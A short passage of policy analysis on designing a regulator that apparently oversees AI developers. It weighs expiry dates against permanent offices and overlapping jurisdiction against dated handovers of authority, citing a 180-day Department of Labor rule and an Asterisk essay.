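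Expiry dates make it harder to recruit and keep staff than reviews do. A specialist who could take a permanent job at a developer will probably want more money to join an office that may close in 18 months, and those already there may leave before the vote on renewal. A new regulator would then lose people who had just begun to develop shared norms. Legislators can avoid much of this by making the office permanent and putting the expiry date on a single exceptional power, such as emergency suspension.

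Whether divided authority blurs responsibility depends on how legislators divide it. Under the 180-day rule, the Department of Labor is responsible until the deadline, after which the employee can turn to a court, so everyone can tell from the date who failed to act. If several states and a federal agency can all investigate the same incident from the first day, each may assume that another will do it, and a developer may face conflicting orders. Overlap does protect against one captured or hostile agency, which is why the Asterisk essay favours it. For urgent safety decisions, however, a dated handover from one named body to another gives much of that protection while keeping responsibility clear.
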